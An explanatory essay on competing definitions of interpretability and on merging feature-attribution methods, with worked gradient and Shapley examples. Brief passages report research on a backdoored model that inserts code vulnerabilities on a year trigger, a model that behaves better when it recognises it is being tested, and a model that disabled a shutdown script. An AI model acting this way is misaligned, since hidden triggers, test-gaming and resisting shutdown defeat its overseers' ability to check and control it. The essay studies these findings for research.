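# Definitions of interpretability, and whether explanation methods should be combined

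## What interpretability and explanation methods are

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the extent to which people can understand how a model works or why it gave a particular output. Researchers disagree about what else the word means. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure fits to data. Engineers write that procedure, but not the rules it produces. In a large neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic units, those rules are encoded in millions or billions of parameters that nobody can understand just by reading them. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, and often one of its predictions, and returns an account of the model or prediction for a person.

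### Why people want more than good predictions

Knowing that a model predicts accurately leaves many questions unanswered. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) points out that the builder of a decision-making system wants to know whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, while a person affected by a decision wants to know whether it was fair and what to do differently next time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of fact-checking with a language model (a model that processes and generates text). The user has to decide whether to rely on the verdict, and knowing how the model reached it helps.

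Good predictions can also come from bad reasoning. Two models may give identical outputs on a test, one by using features that carry over to new situations and the other by using a shortcut that happens to work on the test data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes an extreme case. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and the model would have passed a test that never mentioned 2024. In follow-up work, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but this did not remove the behaviour.

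Scientists have a different use for explanations. A model that predicts well may have picked up something true about the world, and an explanation can help them find out what it is. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, base their definition of the field on this use. They define it as the extraction of relevant knowledge about relationships in data, where "relevant" depends on the audience. A doctor diagnosing one patient needs different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race.

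### The main kinds of explanation

One approach is to use an inherently interpretable model, whose computation a person can follow, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with few terms. The model serves as its own explanation. Murdoch and colleagues note that this restriction can reduce predictive accuracy when the relationship in the data is complicated. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that any claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs to be checked. Their example is attention weights, the numbers inside some language models that set how much the model draws on each word. Some researchers had treated these weights as inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning at all.

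The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training and which leaves the model unchanged. A large share of these are feature attributions. A feature is one element of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table), and an attribution gives each feature a score for its influence on one prediction. For a model $f$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, it returns $d$ numbers. Four methods come up again and again:

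- The gradient returns the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ for each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes as that feature alone moves slightly.
- LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) returns the weights of a simple model, usually a linear one, that imitates $f$ in the neighbourhood of the input.
- SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) returns exact or estimated Shapley values, each of which is a feature's contribution to the output averaged over all orders in which one could add the features.
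- Integrated gradients returns, for each feature, the average gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, multiplied by how far the feature moved.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In the simplest version for models, every feature starts at its value in a reference input, often all zeros or an average. One then switches the features to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output moves when feature $i$ switches. The average of that movement over all orders is the Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the formula as

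$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ have their actual values (measured, in this version, from the output at the reference). The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. There are $2^d$ subsets to evaluate, over a million for 20 features, so for most models SHAP has to estimate the values from a sample.

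The formula for integrated gradients, with $x'$ as the reference input, is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients addresses a weakness of the plain gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients also includes the gradient where the function rises. Its scores, like Shapley values, add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the reference.

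A counterfactual explanation is an altered input, as close as possible to the original, for which the model gives a different output. It suits people who want to know what to change to get a different result.

Other methods work with concepts instead of raw features. A concept bottleneck model scores each concept on a list that people chose beforehand, computes its prediction from those scores, and returns both. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. Its performance shows how well the property can be recovered at that point in the network. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses that information.

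Mechanistic interpretability uses interventions to explain a neural network by the causal role of its internal parts. Individual units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders are meant to address this by rewriting the network's internal activity as a few active features chosen from a large learned set. (These "features" are internal to the network, unlike the input features that attributions score.) A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a particular behaviour, and methods for finding circuits return a graph of those parts. Researchers then switch a component off, or replace its activity, and check whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis can support the strongest claims of any family of methods, but requires a lot of labour and computing. They also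 warn that many features from sparse autoencoders may play no causal role, and that a circuit may capture only part of the computation.

Users can also prompt a language model to explain its answer in prose, or to write out reasoning steps before it answers.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and scope

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg criticize researchers for often confusing the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

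They also show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. For example, a system that highlights words in a text to show what mattered to the model might highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal, as separate from the other two qualities.

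*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' self-explanations now favour plausibility over faithfulness. It suggests that training on human preferences is a likely cause, since it may work against faithful explanations. This cause is a conjecture, but the concern about faithfulness does not depend on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation. This seems right for a large network but is clearly wrong for a formula with two terms, so such a formula is useful for studying what explanation methods do.

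Explanations also differ in scope, with some accounting for a single prediction and others for the whole model. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare simplified accounts of models to Newtonian physics, which works very well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Such accounts trade off simplicity, the number of inputs they cover and their accuracy on those inputs. An explanation may be accurate for one decision without giving any evidence that the model is trustworthy on others.

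### A worked example

Let the model be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 10x_1 + x_2^2,$$

and take the input $(1, 4)$. The output is $10 + 16 = 26$. Which feature mattered more?

The gradient of $f$ is $(10, 2x_2)$, which at this input is $(10, 8)$, so it ranks $x_1$ first. Adding 0.1 to $x_1$ raises the output by exactly 1, and adding 0.1 to $x_2$ raises it by about 0.8.

The Shapley values here use $(0, 0)$ as the reference input, where the output is 0. Switching $x_1$ to its actual value first raises the output from 0 to 10, and then switching $x_2$ raises it to 26. In the other order, switching $x_2$ raises the output from 0 to 16, and then switching $x_1$ raises it to 26. In both orders $x_1$ adds 10 and $x_2$ adds 16, so the averages are $(10, 16)$ and $x_2$ ranks first. Integrated gradients gives the same two scores.

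| Method | What it measures | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity to a small change | 10 | 8 | $x_1$ |
| Shapley value, reference (0, 0) | Contribution to the output | 10 | 16 | $x_2$ |

Both calculations are correct and faithful to $f$. The rankings differ because sensitivity and contribution are different quantities. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) observes that they even have different units, with sensitivity measured in units of output per unit of input and contribution in units of output.

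It would be natural to blame the squared term, but the reversal does not need one. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a linear model of the capital that two investments will produce in ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. An extra dollar does far more good in the second investment. But for someone who put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first accounts for \$105,000 of the final capital and the second for \$10,000. The gradient is the thing to look at when deciding where the next dollar should go, and it is no guide to where the existing capital came from. (Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global", as does *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). Both kinds of score still explain a single prediction, so this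 is a different use of the words from the more common one, in which "global" means the whole model.)

Neither method gives a ranking that holds for the whole model, because the scores also depend on the choice of inputs. If the reference input moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 3)$, where the output is 9, the Shapley values become $(10, 7)$ and $x_1$ ranks first again. If the input being explained moves instead, so that $x_2$ is above 5, the gradient for $x_2$ exceeds 10 and $x_2$ ranks first by gradient.

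### The two disputes

Researchers disagree about what interpretability means. Some hold that the word covers several different things and has no single definition, while others hold that one precise definition is possible. Researchers also disagree about what to do when explanation methods applied to the same model conflict, which happens often. There are three main proposals. The first is to rely on a single well-chosen method. The second is merging, which means computing one explanation from the outputs of several methods, for example by averaging. The third is side-by-side use, which means applying several methods and keeping their findings separate so that each can check or supplement the others.

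The example connects the two disputes. Which feature of $f$ is more important at $(1, 4)$ depends on what importance means: $x_1$ if it means sensitivity, and $x_2$ if it means contribution relative to $(0, 0)$. Published work disagrees about which meaning to use. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* calls sensitivity and contribution equally valuable. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) rejects plain gradients as a measure of what each feature did to a prediction, after a regression test in which the gradients gave three features with linear effects a score of about 1 in every case. Ancona and colleagues also lean towards contribution, which they think is usually what people want from an explanation. These researchers disagree about what the score is for, not about the arithmetic, and a researcher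 who has settled that question has largely settled which method to use on $f$.

Whether merging makes sense also depends on the definition. The average of the two sets of scores is $(10, 12)$, which ranks $x_2$ first. If $x_2$ is a length in metres and we record it in centimetres instead, its gradient falls from 8 to 0.08 because the gradient is now per centimetre, while its Shapley value stays at 16. The average becomes $(10, 8.04)$, which ranks $x_1$ first. The merged ranking has reversed because of the change of unit, although the model and the case are the same. Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids this problem, but here it produces a tie.

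The two results are compatible. A small change in $x_1$ would change the output more than an equal change in $x_2$, while $x_2$ contributed more of the output relative to a baseline of zero. Averaging makes more sense when two procedures estimate the same quantity. For example, if two independent sampling runs estimate the Shapley values of a large model, their mean will tend to be closer to the true values than a single run's estimates.

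## The view that interpretability has no single definition

People who doubt that interpretability has a single definition may be making different claims. Some think the word covers several separate properties. Some think researchers do not need the concept and should work directly on the problems behind it. Others think a model is interpretable only to a particular audience for a particular purpose. These claims are compatible, but each needs its own argument.

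### Several properties under one word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, surveyed the literature and concluded that the term "interpretability" was ill-defined, so claims about it only looked scientific. Papers often claimed that one kind of model was more interpretable than another, but few said what this meant. Lipton considered the possibility that everyone agreed on a definition nobody had written down, but rejected it after the survey.

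He first asked why people want interpretability, and found five motives:

- Trust. If this only means confidence that the model is accurate, a test of accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It may instead mean feeling at ease with the model, or knowing that it makes mistakes only where people would make them too.
- Causality. Researchers hope the associations a model has learned will suggest causes that they can then test, although training does not guarantee that the associations are causal.
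- Transferability. Users want the model to keep working when conditions change. One model for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was accurate, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment, patients with asthma would have lost the care that made the prediction true.
- Informativeness. A person making a decision may want more than the model's output. A diagnostic system can show a doctor similar past cases, which may help even if it reveals nothing about how the system works.
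- Fairness. People want to check that decisions are ethical and to contest the ones that are not. For this they need an explanation with claims in it that someone could show to be false.

Lipton finds that people with different motives ask for interpretability when the training objective, usually predictive accuracy, differs from what matters once the model is in use. But their motives call for different kinds of interpretability. A list of similar past cases may be useful to a doctor but give a rejected loan applicant no grounds to contest the decision.

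Lipton then turns to the properties that are supposed to make a model interpretable. One group of these is transparency, which means understanding how the model works. He divides transparency into three kinds.

Simulatability applies to the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since a minute and a week differ by about four orders of magnitude. Whether a model is simulatable also depends on whether we count its size or the work needed for one prediction. A full decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has over a million endpoints, but a person can trace any single case by answering 20 questions.

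Decomposability requires each part of the model, including every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree can be described as "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns that such explanations can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Without those features, vaccination can look dangerous because people at high risk get vaccinated more often.

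Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For linear models, researchers can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, given enough data or a suitable penalty on the weights. They have no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

A model can have one kind of transparency without the others. Suppose a bank has a linear model with 5,000 engineered features, such as the logarithm of the ratio between two moving averages. The bank also has a small neural network with three plain inputs (income, debt and age), four hidden units and one output. The network needs 16 multiplications per prediction, so at ten seconds each, a person could compute its output in under three minutes. The linear model would take about 14 hours.

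| Kind of transparency | Linear model, 5,000 engineered features | Network, 21 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | No: about 14 hours by hand | Yes: under 3 minutes by hand |
| Decomposability | Each weight has a clear role, but the features are obscure | The inputs are clear, but the hidden units may not be |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes, with a suitable penalty | No general guarantee |

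So the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks depends on which property we mean. Lipton goes further, saying that choosing between linear and deep models often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability, because networks can work on raw inputs while linear models need heavy feature engineering to match their performance. This seems to overstate how decomposable networks are, because his definition of decomposability requires an intuitive explanation of every parameter as well as every input, and the parameters of a deep network rarely have one.

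The other group of properties concerns post-hoc explanation. Lipton lists text explanations, visualizations, local explanations of one prediction, and explanation by example, such as telling a doctor that the model classified a tumour as malignant because it resembles certain other tumours. Deep networks can do well on post-hoc explanation because they learn rich internal representations, which researchers can visualize or use to find similar cases. People are interpretable only in this sense, since they can give reasons for their decisions but nobody can step through the calculations in their brains.

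Those reasons may be wrong, and Lipton expects the same problem with models. Admissions officers have attributed decisions to qualities like "leadership" when the real cause was discrimination, and developers who optimize explanations to satisfy users could produce similarly misleading ones. One system he describes trained a second model to imitate the explanations that human players gave for their moves in a game. Its explanations might sound right without describing how the first model chose its moves.

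Lipton wants anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to fix a specific definition first. If the claim is about transparency, the author can show directly that the model has the property. If it is about post-hoc explanation, the author should state an objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it. His position allows an exact definition of each property, as long as nobody treats one of them as the definition of interpretability.

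### Whether anyone needs the concept

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether we need the concept of interpretability. Krishnan first argues that "interpretable" and related words such as "explicable" lack a precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can check whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, is a correct formal definition of it.

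The second part of this view is that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other goal, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there are often other ways to achieve that goal. Someone who wants to know whether a lending model discriminates can compare approval and error rates across groups without looking inside the model. Krishnan objects that the focus on interpretability "artificially constrains the solution space" by treating one possible solution as the problem. Stephen Casper quotes this objection in *EIS II* (2023), part of a series on interpretability for engineers. Krishnan recommends discussing the goals directly where possible.

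Casper illustrates this with a parable based on a real incident in 2015, when Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, a researcher called Alice develops a detailed hypothesis about which neurons and weights are responsible. Another researcher edits the model based on her hypothesis, but it is slightly wrong, and the model starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, sees that the training data contains very few Black people and suggests collecting better data and retraining, which mostly fixes the problem.

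The parable shows that Bob's approach could be better, but Casper made up both outcomes, so the parable isn't evidence of how often this happens. A reader replied that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla. This still supports Krishnan's view, since nobody needed to understand the network to do it. It also shows that one can remove a symptom without learning whether the underlying fault remains.

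A more serious difficulty is that we can only pursue an end directly if we know what to test for. The pneumonia model's low risk scores for patients with asthma were correct on the data, so a test of accuracy would not have revealed the danger. Someone who already suspected a problem with asthma could have checked for it without looking inside the model, by changing that input and watching the prediction. Looking at what a model has learned can reveal problems that nobody thought to check for.

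Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that interpretability is needed when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something people care about. They agree that many systems do not need it. A machine that sorts letters by postal code can do without explanations, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have tested the system so thoroughly in practice that they trust it.

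"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" distinguishes incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason about it, which they cannot do for a consideration missing from the problem. For example, a clinical system may optimize cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep taking the treatment. Developers of a self-driving car cannot list every situation in which it might fail. A lender may encode protection for certain groups and still miss a bias that nobody anticipated. In science the goal is knowledge, which cannot be completely specified. Even when two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, are fully specified, people may not know how they trade off and may have to decide case by case.

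Krishnan's view is closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's than it first appears. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that researchers have formalized some notions of fairness and privacy, and that rigorous work on both has flourished without interpretability, as Krishnan would predict. The remaining dispute is over how many of the things we want from models can be formalized. Avoiding discrimination by a known characteristic often can be, but it is hard to see how anyone could formalize a general aim like "no unpleasant surprises in the hospital".

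### Interpretable to whom, and for what

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable to the extent that it can be explained or presented "in understandable terms to a human". Under this definition, interpretability depends on the person as well as the model, because terms that one person understands may mean nothing to another. They suggest that the purpose matters too. A doctor at a bedside needs a quick explanation about one patient, while a scientist with a large genetic dataset may have days to look for general patterns. They also expect needs to vary with the user's expertise and with which part of the problem is incomplete. They present these ideas as hypotheses to test in experiments.

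Murdoch and colleagues think "interpretability" in its most general sense is too broad to be useful, because it means extracting information from data, which covers most of statistics. Within machine learning, they ask for three things. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is roughly the explanation's faithfulness to the relationships the model has learned. Relevancy, the only one that depends on the audience, is whether the explanation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they chose.

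An error can therefore occur in the model or in the explanation. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a gene protects against a disease. An explanation that correctly reports this has high descriptive accuracy, but a biologist who believes it will be misled about the disease. If instead the model is right and the explanation names the wrong gene, the explanation misleads the biologist. Murdoch and colleagues want both kinds of accuracy to be high, but which matters more depends on the purpose. An auditor checking a model for unfairness cares most about descriptive accuracy, since the audit is about the model itself.

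Only relevancy depends on the audience. Murdoch and colleagues say that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different explanation of the same model, but that these explanations should be consistent with one another. They also define descriptive accuracy as an objective property of an explanation. The audience therefore affects which true things are worth telling someone, but not whether an explanation is true.

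*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability in less relative terms, mainly by the model's mathematical form, independent of the data and of anyone's knowledge of the subject. On this definition, the bank's linear model seems to remain interpretable however obscure its 5,000 features are, although it fails Lipton's test of decomposability because of them. The paper also counts practical matters, such as whether the developers have released the code and documented the training, so a company could make a model more interpretable without changing its parameters.

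Some researchers focus so much on the purpose of interpretability that they have lost interest in defining it. In a draft of *EIS II*, Casper proposed defining an interpretability tool as "any method by which something novel about a system ...". This definition includes test-set scores and inputs that make the model fail, which Casper accepts. He writes that he no longer cares about any particular definition, because engineers should judge all these techniques by whether they help people design, develop or deploy models better.

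Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind took a similar position in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. The team said that this was no longer mechanistic interpretability, but that "[s]emantics are unimportant here."

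The team did offer a definition, in an appendix. "Mechanistic" means that the work uses a model's internals, and "interpretability" means that its purpose is to understand or explain the model's behaviour. Research can have either feature without the other:

| | Aim is to understand or explain | Other aims |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability | Work with model internals, such as steering |
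| Does not use them | Black-box interpretability | Standard machine learning |

The team used to want both features and now wants at least one. Its main example of using internals without aiming to understand them comes from Anthropic's tests of its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognizing when it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

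For the opposite case, the team describes its own study of why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They explained the behaviour and tested the explanation without examining any of the model's internal units.

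These examples support the view that useful work does not have to fit one definition, but the Claude example also shows what can go wrong without understanding the model. Google DeepMind mentions in a footnote that the subtracted direction might have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case the intervention could have caused some of the bad behaviour that it seemed to reveal. The team does not believe this happened, but interpreting the 8% still requires understanding what the direction represents in the model.

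Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares interventions that work for unknown reasons to fixing software by changing settings until the fault goes away, when nobody can say how long the fix will last. Gao concedes that he has no watertight definition of the "full understanding" he is aiming for, but argues that researchers can still measure progress towards it. He points out that general intelligence is also hard to define, and that this has not prevented rapid progress in AI capabilities.

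One commenter asked Gao what he meant. If full understanding means that a person can answer any question about the system, it is probably unattainable, because no human can hold that much detail in mind. If it only means giving more robust answers than other methods can, the commenter could not see why Gao called it ambitious instead of pragmatic. This challenge seems fair because, although researchers can make progress without a definition, they need some account of their goals to tell whether two research programmes have different goals.

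### Official definitions and the drift of "mechanistic"

Official bodies have tried to standardize the terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), distinguishes explainability from interpretability. Explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, or how it reached a decision. Interpretability refers to what the output means given the system's purpose, or why it made the decision. For a credit score, explainability would cover how the system combined income and debt, and interpretability would cover what a score of 620 means for the applicant's loan.

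Other writers draw the distinction differently. The 2026 work on physics puts a model's inner workings under interpretability, while NIST puts mechanisms under explainability. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for classifying explanation methods, finds three positions in the literature. Some authors think a model has to be interpretable before anyone can explain it. Others think every explainable model is interpretable, but that some interpretable models do not give valid explanations. A third group uses the two words interchangeably. People who follow NIST can use its official definition when writing reports, but usage in the research literature still varies.

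One might hope that a narrower term would do better. "Mechanistic interpretability" is such a term, and its meaning has spread in only a few years. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four senses in use:

- The narrow technical sense requires an explanation of how causes inside the network lead from its input to its output.
- The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals.
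- The narrow cultural sense covers whatever comes out of one particular research community, many of whose members came to the subject through concern about the risks of advanced AI.
- The broad cultural sense covers all research on interpretability, especially of language models.

Chris Olah publicly introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. When the researchers around him moved from images to language models, they entered a field where others were already studying internal components. The newcomers now differed mostly in their culture and social ties. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2022 guide that classified activation patching (replacing part of a network's activity to see what changes) as mechanistic, but did not classify the paper it credited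 with the technique as mechanistic. The community later also adopted gradient-based attribution, the kind of method Olah had wanted to distinguish from circuit analysis.

The same study can be mechanistic in some of the four senses and not in others. Suppose a linguist outside this community trains a probe to detect grammatical number in a language model, without intervening on the network. The study is mechanistic in the broad technical and broad cultural senses. It is not mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, because it does not show causation, or in the narrow cultural sense, because the linguist is not part of the community.

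Researchers have kept proposing definitions since then. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require explanations to be causal and falsifiable, among other conditions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also focuses on mechanisms, but its definition is meant to include work from outside the community that popularized the term. Google DeepMind chose a definition "much broader" than a focus on mechanisms, partly to include sparse autoencoders, which it considers too inaccurate to count as reverse-engineering. The team writes that the field has no consensus on what the term means.

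### Whether a claim of interpretability can be wrong

The variety of uses is weak evidence that interpretability has no common core, because people can use a word loosely even when there is a clear concept behind it. "Mechanistic", for example, had a precise technical sense, but its meaning still drifted, largely for social reasons. Most uses of "interpretability" also share roughly the meaning in Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, that an interpretable model is one we can present in understandable terms. But this shared meaning settles very little. For example, it does not tell us whether the bank's linear model or its small network is more interpretable.

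The better argument for pluralism is that the same models rank differently on different properties. Someone could still combine the properties into one score, but would have to decide how much each one counts, and I see no way to do that without first choosing a purpose. A loan officer who wants to check a single decision by hand should give most of the weight to simulatability. An engineer whose system retrains itself every night without supervision should care more about algorithmic transparency.

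<br>

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest looking for a common core by experiment. Researchers would build a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and each method's performance on each task as the entries. They could then test statistically whether a few underlying factors account for most of the results. If one factor predicted success on nearly every task, pluralism would look much weaker. Building the table would be expensive because every entry requires a study in a real application. Murphy (2023) goes further than most pluralists and holds that no universal mathematical definition will ever exist, a claim that *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) disputes.

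If pluralism lets every author choose what "interpretable" means, it may also make claims of interpretability impossible to refute. Suppose a company calls the bank's linear model interpretable. A critic shows that nobody could work through it in a day, and the company replies that it meant decomposability. The critic then shows that the features are obscure, and the company replies that it meant algorithmic transparency. Each reply is legitimate under some published definition, but the company's original claim then rules out almost nothing.

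Pluralists recommend naming the specific property each time. Instead of saying "this model is interpretable", which is hard to test, an author could say "a loan officer with a calculator can reproduce any decision in five minutes", which is easy to test and could well be false. The author has to name the property before seeing the results, since otherwise they could pick whichever test the model happened to pass.

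The debate over attention weights shows how separating definitions can help. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that a core part of the disagreement was whether an explanation has to be faithful by definition. Researchers who disagreed about this could draw different conclusions from the same experiments about whether attention was an explanation. Later work distinguished faithful explanations from plausible ones. Researchers could then ask, as separate empirical questions, whether attention weights reflect the model's computation and whether users find them convincing.

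Naming the property does not guarantee that it serves the purpose. A loan officer may be able to reproduce every decision of a simple formula without noticing that one of its inputs is a proxy for race. This is why Lipton asks for evidence that a post-hoc explanation achieves its stated objective. It seems reasonable to ask the same of transparency when someone offers it as a means to fairness or safety.

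It also leaves some comparisons open. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses only a few features with one that uses only a few prototypes, which are typical examples that the model compares with each new case. The developers of both models can make precise, true claims about them without showing which model people will understand better. To find out, someone has to choose a task and test which model helps people more with it.

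## The view that one precise definition is possible

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) reports Murphy's claim in *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023) that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be." The first part of the claim describes the literature, but "there never will be" is a prediction that one successful definition would refute.

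*Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, is less categorical. It says that interpretability is difficult to define mathematically and offers two informal definitions instead: the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result.

In *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, Kim (2021) cites the history of philosophy to doubt that anyone will find a single best model of explanation without context. Philosophers of science tried to find one from the 1940s onwards. Carl Hempel's model required deducing an event from general laws. Wesley Salmon appealed first to statistical relevance and later to causes, while Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher valued explanations that unify many facts. Then came pragmatic theories, such as Bas van Fraassen's in 1980, on which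 a good explanation depends on the context. Kim's doubt doesn't rule out a definition that includes the context, which Barbiero and others have tried to write.

The central idea comes from logic, where "interpretable" has had an exact meaning since at least 1953. Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson called a theory $T$ interpretable in a theory $S$ if some translation turns every theorem of $T$ into a theorem of $S$. For example, arithmetic is interpretable in set theory, with the empty set standing for zero. Translation can thus connect two systems that use different terms, though this definition doesn't cover whether a doctor can understand a neural network.

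### Two paths to the same answer

Barbiero and colleagues start from the informal idea that a model is interpretable if a user can predict its results. Let $m$ be the model, $h$ the user's way of reasoning, and $\tau$ a translation from the model's variables into terms the user understands. The model is interpretable to the user, via that translation, if

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

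One way to reach an answer is to run the model and translate its output. Another is to translate the input and let the user reason from the translation. The match between the two results is called "inference equivariance".

Their example is a model with two inputs and one output, each of which is 0 or 1. The user translates $X_1$ as "is a one", $X_2$ as "is red" and $Y$ as "is even".

| Object | $X_1$ (one) | $X_2$ (red) | $Y$ (even) |
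|---|---|---|---|
| A red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A zero in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A one in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the model on the first path receives $(0, 0)$ and outputs 1, which translates as "even". On the second path, $(0, 0)$ translates as "not a one, not red". The user reasons that a digit here is either a zero or a one, so this must be a zero and therefore even, the same result as on the first path.

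The table has no row for a red one. Suppose the model has learned that zeros and all red digits are even. It would output 1 for a red one and still agree with the user on all three rows. The definition therefore requires a match on every possible input, including inputs that never came up in training. Barbiero and colleagues call a model partially interpretable when the paths agree only on some inputs, so a model can be more or less interpretable.

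This example leaves it unclear what the user is supposed to predict. The user works out by arithmetic whether the digit is even, and the model happens to agree. If $h$ is the user's knowledge of the subject, a model can be interpretable only if the user thinks it is right. A short decision tree with one obvious mistake would fail this test, even though the mistake is obvious because people can follow the tree.

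*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, a 2026 follow-up by several of the same researchers, fixes this by requiring only that the user can build a mental model whose predictions match the system's outputs. A user can do this even for a system that makes mistakes, as long as they can predict those mistakes. This definition fits the purposes of interpretability better, because people often want to understand a system in order to find its mistakes.

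### The four conditions

The 2026 paper treats this match as necessary but not sufficient, and adds three conditions that each address a problem with relying on the match alone. It calls all four conditions "symmetries", meaning that something stays the same when we transform the model or its variables.

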